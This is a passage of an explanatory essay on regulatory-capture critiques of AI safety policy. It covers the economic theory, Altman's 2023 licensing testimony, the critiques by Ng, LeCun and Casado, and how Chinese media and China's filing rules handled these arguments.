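# How Chinese commentators use Western regulatory-capture critiques of AI safety

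## What regulatory capture is, and who comments on AI in China

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain, often by keeping out their rivals. Economists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines and oil, and since 2023 it has become a common charge in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Some of their leaders warn that AI could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control, and have asked governments for rules. Western critics, including open-source developers, AI researchers and later US officials, respond with the capture argument, which holds that these warnings help the labs lobby for rules that burden competitors. Chinese journalists and scholars quote these critics, and some Chinese commentators go on to make a hegemony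 argument, which holds that AI safety, as the West defines it, serves American dominance over other countries.

Regulatory capture is an accusation against companies and hegemony is an accusation against a state, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. Both arguments rely on theory whose claims are more careful than those of most people who invoke it.

### Stigler's theory and its correction

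Accounts of regulatory capture usually start with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treated the state's power to coerce as a resource that industries try to use. An industry may want a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler argued that a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He concluded that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

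Stigler's "as a rule" has not held up well. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that within a few years the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to reconcile with an industry controlling its regulator. They also question his evidence. Stigler had found that American states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks. He took this as a sign of railway influence, because trucks competed with trains on short hauls and the railways wanted tight limits there. But thinly populated states tend to have long hauls and also have less to fear from heavy trucks on empty roads, so a regulator who cared only about the public could have produced the same pattern.

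Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tried to define capture so that evidence could refute a claim of it. On their definition, capture occurs when regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended the shift and plausibly caused much of it. An industry's gain from a rule doesn't prove any of this, since the gain could be an accident or a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but think capture is more often over-diagnosed than missed.

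Carpenter and Moss also classify capture by how much harm it does. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, and weak if the industry has made the rule somewhat worse but the public is still better off with it. Critics of regulation often treat any sign of industry influence as a reason to abolish a rule, but that is justified only if the capture is strong.

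### Who bears the cost of a rule

Stigler explained why firms want barriers, and Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a barrier can cost a large firm so little. They compare raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The large firm sells the most, so it loses money fastest, and the reward is distant and uncertain. Raising competitors' costs avoids both the losses and the wait. The competitors cut output at once, the price rises, and the large firm profits even if nobody leaves the market. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

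In their model, a dominant firm chooses its output *x* and a cost-raising strategy *a* to maximise its profit, *px* − *C*(*x*, *a*), where *p* is the price and *C* the firm's own costs. It can sell only what its small competitors leave over, *x* = *D*(*p*) − *S*(*p*, *a*), where *D* is total demand and *S* the competitors' supply. A higher *a* reduces *S*. The strategy is profitable if, at an unchanged output, it raises the price by more than it raises the dominant firm's average cost. A firm can therefore rationally support a rule that costs it money. The dominant firm gains nothing, however, if all the customers would leave at the slightest price rise.

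As Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, that model, like most of the older theory, deals with costs that vary with output. Much of the cost of AI regulation is probably fixed. An audit or a licence application costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so the burden on a firm depends on how much revenue it can spread that cost over.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law makes every developer of a large AI model spend $10 million a year on testing, audits and lawyers. A second version exempts developers with revenue below $500 million.

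| Fictitious firm | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mid-sized developer | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the start-up's burden is 500 times the large developer's, and it probably closes or never opens. The exemption reduces the start-up's cost to zero and leaves the large developer's unchanged, so the mid-sized firm is now the worst placed. A firm with revenue of $490 million also has a reason to stop growing, because another $10 million in sales would add $10 million in costs.

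Licensing requires developers to get official permission before they train or release certain models. Which developers it hurts therefore depends on the threshold and the quantity it measures. A revenue threshold spares the start-up in the table, but a computing-power threshold might not if the start-up trains a very large model on its investors' money. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, could be especially exposed to a computing-power threshold, since they may earn little from a model that was expensive to train.

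An exemption alone does not refute the charge of capture, either. Stigler expected politics to give small firms better terms than the market would. The original US oil import scheme gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil input and the largest 3.8 percent, but Stigler still thought it served the industry at the public's expense. An exemption removes one mechanism of capture for the firms it covers, a fixed cost too high for a newcomer to bear.

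### Motive, effect and risk

Stigler's account has no obvious place for people who want a rule because they believe in it, but Bruce Yandle's does. Yandle reviewed proposed regulations as a government economist in the 1970s. He expected industry to hate the expensive ones, but found that some companies feared losing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal liquor when the legal shops are shut. The two groups need not conspire or even talk. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has applied the scheme to AI and cast "AI safety advocates" as the Baptists, which treats them as sincere without settling whether they are right.

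The sentence "the labs spread fear to kill off open source" combines one claim about the labs' motive, another about how the rules they favour would affect competition, and a third that the danger is not real. People who have made a decent case for one of these claims often write as though they had done so for all three.

Evidence of why someone supported a regulation does not show what the regulation did. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars quoted the letter for generations as proof of capture. As Carpenter and Moss observe, it proves only that one interested observer predicted the commission would come round to the railways' view. Similarly, a leaked memo in which an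 AI executive hoped that licensing would drive smaller rivals out of business would be damning about the executive, but it would not show that the law had that effect, because the law might contain an exemption that defeated the plan.

Stigler, by contrast, told economists to infer a law's intended effects from its actual ones. The problem, according to the economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, is that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. In the invented example above, the large developer gains an advantage over its small rival whether it lobbied for the law, fought it or ignored it.

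Neither motive nor effect shows whether the risk is real. Bootleggers profit from a ban on Sunday alcohol sales whether or not drink ruins families. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a related argument about medicines by the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and large established firms can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators, but the requirement may still do more good than harm. Outsiders have reason to discount what an interested company says, but its interest is no reason to discount evidence they can check for themselves.

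Even when a risk is real, firms may still be lobbying for regulation out of self-interest. Yandle thought that self-interested campaigns for regulation succeed best where there is "an overarching public concern to be addressed", which suggests that a real danger hides self-interest better than an imaginary one. A rule against a real danger can also be badly drafted and shut out competitors needlessly without reducing the danger.

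The final verdict on capture depends on all three claims, because Carpenter and Moss's test depends on where the public interest lies. If catastrophic risk is serious and a licensing rule reduces it, a rule that also happens to protect OpenAI is at worst weakly captured and should be repaired. If the risk is imaginary, the same rule may be strongly captured and should be repealed. Two people can therefore agree on every lobbying record and compliance cost but still disagree about capture, because they disagree about the risk.

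Industries also lobby for weaker rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), note that most people who talk about capture in AI mean Stigler's version, in which established firms seek strict rules to block newcomers. The policy experts they interviewed in early 2024 mostly worried about the reverse: weak regulation, or none. Competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews. One of those experts thought that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, but that argument is weaker where a rival can train a good model for much less. Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The sample is small and excludes anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so it shows how outside experts saw the problem, not what the companies wanted.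 Claims by some corporate accusers also have to be discounted for self-interest. Wei and colleagues say that these accusers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, seem to have interests of their own.

Later work also supports this. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they class as capture mechanisms. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake, which are mostly arguments for less regulation. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs, and news articles show what reporters chose to cover. People can also use safety arguments to oppose regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2024 responded to SB 1047, a proposed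 California law, by calling the immaturity of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

AI is easy to capture in either direction. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons: the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise ask the dominant firms for advice, though those firms have a stake in the answer.

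### Discourse power, and who is speaking in China

Chinese commentators bring to this debate the concept of 话语权 (*huàyǔ quán*), which has no exact English equivalent but is usually translated as "discourse power". It means the ability to set the concepts and rules by which people judge an issue. The last character can mean either "right" or "power", as DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) explains, so the term covers both a complaint about not being heard and an ambition to lead. Xi Jinping gave it official weight in a speech to a national propaganda conference on August 19, 2013, when he called for stronger Chinese discourse power abroad and complained that major Western media control world opinion. At a Politburo study session in May 2021, according to Chen, in *Discourse Power*, Xi asked for international discourse power to match China's national strength. The term also applies to technical standards.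 In 2016 Wang Xiujun, then a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told a standards committee that "whoever sets standards has discourse power". A reader who thinks this way has reason to ask who gains from a Western definition of a dangerous AI model, though the answer doesn't settle whether the definition is any good.

How much a Chinese text proves depends on who published it. Technology accounts on WeChat, a messaging app that is also a publishing platform, are the furthest from the state. Two of them, AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), each have millions of followers, and mainstream sites regularly republish them. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) traced how Chinese outlets handled four Western essays on advanced AI, and found mostly neutral summaries. AI Era published its summary of a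 long essay by Amodei a day after the original. Such accounts are good evidence of which Western arguments reach Chinese engineers and enthusiasts, and how quickly, but poor evidence of agreement, since a writer can summarize an argument without endorsing it.

Business outlets such as TMTPost (钛媒体), Huxiu (虎嗅) and Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) write for investors and managers. Their essays show how commercially minded writers interpret the motives of American companies. Readers who follow markets may find the capture argument appealing because it explains warnings about AI's dangers by the profit companies could make from them. Private outlets still work under censorship, so outsiders can't tell whether a writer leaves out a passage from disagreement or caution. Wallstreetcn, for example, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph naming the Chinese Communist Party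 as a threat. The AI Frontiers analysis attributes such cuts mostly to editors and contributors, with no sign of a state order.

University think tanks are closer to government, and their work can feed into rules. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe how this happened in 2023. In April, the Cyberspace Administration published a strict draft regulation on generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while Baidu and other large companies quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final version, issued in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. A think-tank paper is therefore evidence that officials may hear an argument, not that they accept it. Even in the 2023 case, it is hard to separate the scholars'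 influence on the regulator from the companies'.

State media have a more explicit duty. According to Wilson Center's *Xi Jinping's Speech on Chinese Communist Party Media Work*, Xi told the heads of the main state outlets in February 2016 that Chinese media are all "surnamed Party". When Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account run by the state broadcaster, attacks an American company, that is reasonable evidence of a line the propaganda system is willing to promote. State ownership alone is weaker evidence. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site, also covered Amodei's essay and "AI 2027", a Western scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. The AI Frontiers analysis concluded in May 2026 that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI, though it based this on the reception of only four essays.

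Only official statements are direct evidence of government policy, and some commit the government to more than others. A regulation from the Cyberspace Administration binds companies. A leader's speech sets a direction that ministries then interpret. A foreign ministry spokesperson's reply to a reporter states a diplomatic position, which may have little to do with how the government regulates its own AI firms. Even a widely read commentator's essay on Huxiu or WeChat has no official force.

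## 2023: Licensing proposals and the charge that fear protects large firms

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his own. Technology executives usually oppose new rules when they appear before Congress, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part. Others wondered what OpenAI stood to gain, and over the rest of the year they developed that suspicion into the regulatory-capture argument about AI.

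### What Altman asked for

In his opening statement, published in *Transcript* (Hendrix 2023), Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a threshold of capabilities. His written testimony was slightly softer, suggesting "licensing or registration requirements", according to Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*. Registration would only require a developer to tell the government about a model, not to wait for permission. The hearing itself dealt mostly with licences. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power plants and asked whether such tools should need a licence, and Altman answered that OpenAI had been calling for this.

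Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models above that scale would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would then audit whether the model met the standards.

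It was much less clear which developers would need a licence. Pressed by Senator Jon Ossoff to speak off the cuff, Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, though he wasn't sure it was the best. He preferred to define dangerous capabilities, such as influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs, or helping to create new biological agents. The biological example is fairly specific, but the one about influence would arguably have covered ChatGPT. Yet Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, and that the models of the day didn't need them.

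Altman was clearer about whom he wanted to spare, telling Ossoff that a new law should not stop small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale, although some rules might still apply to them. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman said that regulation could slow American industry until China or someone else moved ahead, and that it could impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". The second peril is much the same as the regulatory-capture argument made against Altman. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who was testifying beside him, immediately added regulatory capture to the list. Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

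The objection and an exemption meant to answer it therefore both came up at the hearing itself. In a critical report on the hearing, Vice warned that licensing would harm smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects, but did not mention that Altman had proposed to exempt them.

OpenAI put the exemption in writing later that month. *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (Bryson, 2023) quotes the passage, in which Altman and two co-authors wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, accused Altman of asking governments to protect OpenAI's hold on the market and of trying to keep most AI free of regulation. The two charges are compatible, since a company could well want strict rules for powerful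 systems that don't exist yet and light ones for the products it already sells. Altman's answer to Hirono fits that reading.

The exemption means that not every start-up needs a licence, which refutes the crude version of the capture argument. But it helps successful start-ups less, because a small firm whose model crosses the capability threshold needs the same licence as Google.

Licensing would also be harder on developers of open-weight models, even those who can afford the application. If the agency Altman proposed withdrew a licence, a company that runs the model on its own servers could switch it off, but a developer who had published the weights couldn't, because other people would already have copies. A regulator who wants to be able to withdraw licences would therefore have to be much stricter with open-weight models at the outset, or refuse them altogether above the threshold.

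Altman told Senator Cory Booker that he expected only a few companies to be able to build the most advanced models, because of the resources required. When Booker asked whether this was dangerous, Altman said it had both benefits and dangers. The government would have fewer leading developers to watch, but consumers needed enough of them to have a choice. Critics could have made more of this answer, because it treats concentration as partly good for safety, which is what the open-source side feared, though it doesn't show that Altman wanted to shut anyone out.

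Not all large companies agreed with him. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections, and to rely on existing regulators. Graham could hardly believe that IBM saw no need for a new agency.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Congress had created no licensing agency and he was no longer asking for one. He praised American innovation and urged the country not to "make a silly mistake", in testimony that Fortune (2025) called worlds away from his 2023 appearance. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he described the Trump administration's voluntary review of a forthcoming OpenAI model as a "productive process". Cynics and sympathisers alike can say that he gave up on licensing once Washington lost interest. On Carpenter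 and Moss's definition, there was no capture by licensing because policy never changed, so critics can at most allege that the 2023 proposal was an attempt at capture.

### The memo about moats

Twelve days before the hearing, Patel and Ahmad (2023) had published a leaked memo by a Google researcher in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that protects a firm from competitors. Fortune (2023) identified the researcher as Luke Sernau, an engineer who had posted the memo in early April on an internal system, where colleagues shared it thousands of times.

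Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI were watching each other while open-source developers overtook both. Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked in March 2023, and within weeks outsiders were adapting it with a technique called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to adjust its behavior. This could take an evening on a good laptop. Sernau wrote that these developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

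The $100 paid only for adapting LLaMA, and Meta had already paid for the more expensive work of training it from scratch. The makers of Vicuna, one of Sernau's main examples, had also trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. This was an early case of distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Vicuna had matched Google's chatbot in a test that Sernau himself called suspect. The rivals he feared were cheap because large companies had already spent so much, and these rivals might fall behind again with each new generation of large models. Patel and Ahmad noted that the memo was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

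The memo does not mention lobbying. Sernau advised Google to cooperate with open-source developers and to publish the weights of some small models, which is roughly the opposite of getting the government to stop them. Critics added the link to regulation. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* suggests in its title that a law might protect OpenAI if technology could not. That is a reasonable hypothesis about motive, but the memo came from a competitor and did not describe OpenAI's plans.

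The memo and the testimony don't fit together neatly. Sernau was worried about small models, most of them under 20 billion parameters, which Altman's threshold would have left alone. A licence would have hurt open-source developers only if they caught up with the frontier, as Sernau expected, and Altman had told Booker that few companies could afford to get there. If Altman was right, the cost already protected OpenAI from most competitors, and it hardly needed a licensing rule as well. Licensing would block only rivals that were good enough to cross the threshold but too poor to get through the licensing process. Hardly anyone fitted that description in 2023, when no open-weight model matched OpenAI's GPT-4, though a company planning a few years ahead might still have wanted the barrier in place.

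### Ng, LeCun and Casado

At first the criticism was mostly conditional. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Vice in May that OpenAI and Google "could use" licensing to slow down competitors that lacked the money or lawyers to comply. He also worried that if officials believe only AI companies understand AI, the companies can choose what they answer for and how anyone checks it. Critics have tended to neglect this second concern, which an exemption for small firms would not address.

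By the end of the month, The Economist took it as given that tech giants wanted regulation and set out to explain why, in *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023). In September the venture capitalist Bill Gurley attacked regulatory capture in AI and credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). Two days later, Lazzaro (2023) responded with *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*, which discussed what opponents of regulation stood to gain.

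At the end of October, two of the best-known researchers in the field made the accusation outright. One was Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain, one of Google's AI research teams, and taught at Stanford. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that this fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists". Business Insider summarised his claim as Big Tech lying about some of the risks. Ng repeated the complaint in his newsletter. In his Halloween letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he wrote that talk of extinction was scaring young people away from the field. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he asked governments not to outlaw open-source software or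 stifle its development.

Ng made the case at more length to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he granted that some people who spread fears of AI were sincere, but listed several incentives to exaggerate. He said large companies could use the fear to get licensing or heavy reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Non-profits could raise money to fight dangers they had made up, and individuals could gain fame and speaking fees. He named no company and cited no lobbying record, so his argument rests on who would benefit. He also defended a position on how to regulate AI, which has held up better than the accusation.

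Ng wanted governments to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared a large model to a powerful electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, he argued, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, so a sensible government regulates medical devices and not motors. He was criticizing rules that measure risk by computing power, such as the White House's executive order of that autumn. His objection is fair against computing power, the measure Altman had called easiest. It is weaker against the capability measure Altman preferred, since a rule about models that can help make a biological weapon does not depend on their size.

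Ng wanted obligations to grow with an application's risk and reach. In his view, a company whose chatbot talks to 100 million people should have to be more open about it than a researcher with 100 users, and could more easily afford to be. He and Altman agreed that small developers should get lighter treatment but disagreed about how to measure a developer's size. The table applies each measure to four invented developers.

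| Invented developer | Threshold by computing power | Threshold by capability | Threshold by number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lab with a small, weak model and 100 users | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Company with a modest chatbot and 100 million users | Exempt | Exempt | Regulated |
| Start-up that trains a huge, very capable open-weight model but serves few users itself | Regulated | Regulated | Exempt |
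| Start-up that builds a very capable model cheaply and has few users | Exempt | Regulated | Exempt |

OpenAI and Google would probably fall under the rules in every column. The main dispute is over the start-up in the third row. Ng's measure exempts it however dangerous its model might be in other people's hands, while Altman's could stop it from publishing the weights.

Whether that trade-off is justified depends on the size of the risk, which Ng, unlike most people who make the capture argument, tried to estimate. He broke an AI takeover that ends in human extinction into three steps. He put the chance that a leading AI system chooses a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it then gains the means to wipe out humanity at less than 1 in 100. Multiplying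 these upper limits gives 1 in 10 million over a century, or about one extinction in a billion years.

Ng called this an illustration with debatable assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them. Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. A system capable of planning humanity's extinction would presumably also be good at hiding the plan and getting weapons, so the later steps become more likely once the first has happened. If the two later steps each had a 1 in 10 chance, the result would be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher than Ng's. His first figure is as much a guess as the other two. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction, and a full estimate would have to add the others. Ng said he could no more prove that AI won't kill everyone than that radio waves from Earth won't attract hostile aliens. He was entitled to ask for a mechanism, but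 his estimate doesn't justify treating people who fear AI could cause extinction as lobbyists.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting a "regulatory capture" of the AI industry, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He warned that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe.

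The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that LeCun addressed the post to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three scientists who had warned publicly about AI. He complained, as The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) also describes, that their doomsday scenarios helped people who wanted to ban open-source research make their case. He did not accuse them of lobbying. In Yandle's scheme, the executives are the bootleggers and the professors are the Baptists.

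But LeCun did not think the executives were bootleggers either. When Ng's interview appeared, he remarked that "lying" was a big word and that he hadn't used it. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that some of the technology leaders were "genuinely worried", though he thought they were wrong. He attributed their behaviour to a superiority complex that made them believe they could be trusted with AI but the general public could not. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he had made the same point earlier and called the attitude "incredibly arrogant". This explanation is more believable than a plot. Someone who sincerely thinks that only careful people should build a dangerous technology, and that he is one of them, will ask for rules that happen to suit his company. The accusation of capture would also fail Carpenter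 and Moss's test of intent, since on LeCun's account Altman and the others believed they were serving the public interest. Quoting LeCun's post about lobbying without the one about genuine worry makes his view seem harsher than it was.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, submitted *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) to the same Senate forum for its session of December 6. In it, he claimed that calls for restraint and licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" against start-ups. He devoted much of the rest to China, arguing that if regulation slowed American companies, the United States would lose military and economic advantages and the chance to set global norms for AI.

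Of the 2023 statements, Casado's is the most awkward for a Chinese commentator to borrow. Casado argues that licensing is bad because it protects large American firms from the small American firms that would keep the country ahead of China. A writer who wants to use this capture argument against American dominance has to drop the case for American leadership. Altman's testimony presents a similar problem, since he too wanted the United States to lead.

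Casado's evidence was weak. He warned against the "prohibition" of open-source AI without saying who had proposed one. One of his reasons for thinking that open models needed no special oversight was also false. He claimed that the industry had recently solved the "black box" problem, meaning that people cannot explain how a model reaches its answers, but researchers could then explain only fragments of what a large model does.

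### Replies, and the critics' own interests

Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that Google DeepMind was not trying to capture its regulators. He said governments had to start discussing superhuman AI before it existed, because waiting until then might be too late. An accused executive's denial is weak evidence, but LeCun had produced no lobbying documents for Hassabis to answer.

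The scientists' warnings are a bigger problem for the capture argument. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, as VentureBeat notes, giving up a position at one of the companies that supposedly benefited from his warnings. Bengio and Russell were professors, in Montreal and at Berkeley. None of the three had a frontier lab to protect. They could still be wrong, and their warnings could still help companies that did, which was LeCun's point about ammunition. But if independent scientists hold the fear to their own disadvantage, the companies can't have invented it just to promote regulation. Ng's remark about fame and speaking fees is a possible answer, but it would apply equally to famous scientists who say that AI is safe.

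In the week before the quarrel, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. This would be a poor way to keep new competitors out, because a fixed share of the budget weighs equally on large and small firms, unlike the fixed cost of an audit. A company with a research budget of $3 million would spend $1 million, and a company with $3 billion would spend $1 billion.

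The critics had interests of their own. Meta was giving its models away, and Sernau had called it the "one clear winner" of the open-source boom because outsiders were improving its technology for free and it could use their work in its products. A licensing rule that made it hard to publish weights would have threatened that arrangement. LeCun did not hide the connection, and boasted that at least one Big Tech company was releasing its models openly and not lying about extinction. Casado did not mention in his statement that Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups. Ng ran a fund that builds AI companies. In December IBM, whose representative had argued against a licensing agency in May, joined Meta in launching the AI Alliance to promote open development. The Star observed that month that technology leaders who called for regulation wanted different things and were lobbying for rules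 that favoured them.

The critics may still be right, but a reader who discounts Altman's warnings because OpenAI might profit from them also has to discount LeCun's reassurances, because Meta might profit from those. Marcus is harder to place because he wanted a licensing agency but warned that large companies might capture it. He also told the senators that Altman's fear was plainly sincere to anyone sitting next to him.

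### Chinese coverage in 2023

Ng was an obvious person for Chinese journalists to quote because he had been chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu from 2014 to 2017. It is hard to tell how much they used his argument at the time, because very few datable Chinese texts on the subject are easy to find.

The clearest is a report on Altman's hearing by Sina Tech (新浪科技), part of a large mainland news portal. uSMART, a Hong Kong broker, reposted it on May 17, the day after the hearing, under the title *監管、虛假信息、失業,OpenAI在這場可能決定Chatgpt未來的聽證會上都說了些什麼?* (roughly, "Regulation, disinformation, unemployment: what did OpenAI say at the hearing that may decide ChatGPT's future?"). The report relays foreign coverage and neither endorses nor extends any critique. If anything, it is friendly to Altman. It says the senators received him more warmly than they had received Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook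 or Shou Zi Chew of TikTok, and seemed to accept his warnings.

At the hearing, Altman proposed a licence for any effort above a certain scale "of capabilities". Sina's passage on regulation describes this as any project above a certain scale (超過一定規模的計劃), so a reader would think of large projects rather than dangerous ones. The passage also omits Marcus's warning about regulatory capture and Altman's answer to it, an exemption for small and open-source developers.

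Sina's passage also reports a remark more relevant to the hegemony argument. Altman suggested that an American agency could help build a worldwide consensus on regulating AI, and thought this realistic because the United States designs and controls most of the supply chain for the necessary computing power. Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China only seven months earlier, so a Chinese commentator could easily have taken Altman's remark as an admission that global AI safety rules would rest on American control of chips, but Sina's passage draws no conclusion from it.

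Other evidence is weaker. BestHub's *Why OpenAI’s Sam Altman Calls for Licensing Powerful AI Models* and *Google’s Internal Memo* are English versions of posts for programmers that seem to come from two Chinese accounts, 21CTO and Continuous Delivery 2.0. They summarise the licensing proposal and the Google memo in a neutral tone, but they are undated, so they can't show what anyone in China read in 2023. Hsiao's *OpenAI proposed license to regulate AI, Baidu urges self content moderation* compared the American proposal with Baidu's call for companies to moderate their own content. The comparison is suggestive because Beijing was writing its own rules for generative AI that year, but the article appeared in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, so it isn't good evidence of mainland opinion.

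It is unclear whether Synced, AI Era, 36Kr, Huxiu, The Paper or the nationalist news site Guancha (观察者网) translated Ng and LeCun that autumn, agreed with them or built on their arguments. WeChat articles are hard to search from outside the app, and some disappear, so the lack of known articles is weak evidence that none were written. The known texts show that Altman's licensing proposal reached mainland readers within a day, as news and without the capture argument.

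## From August 2023: Whether China's own filing rules favour large firms

Two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the Chinese government issued rules that work rather like licensing. Since August 15, 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public has generally had to put it through an official review called filing (备案). If compliance costs protect large AI firms from small ones, the effect should be visible in China, where firms have paid them for three years.

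### How a service gets approved

Filing was much less demanding at first. In March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a registry for recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video or news story for each user. Singer and Sheehan trace the registry to the party's worry that personalised feeds would displace officially approved stories. A company had to report its algorithm within ten working days of launching a service, so the public might be using it before the regulator knew about it. Rules on deepfakes soon extended the duty to synthetic media.

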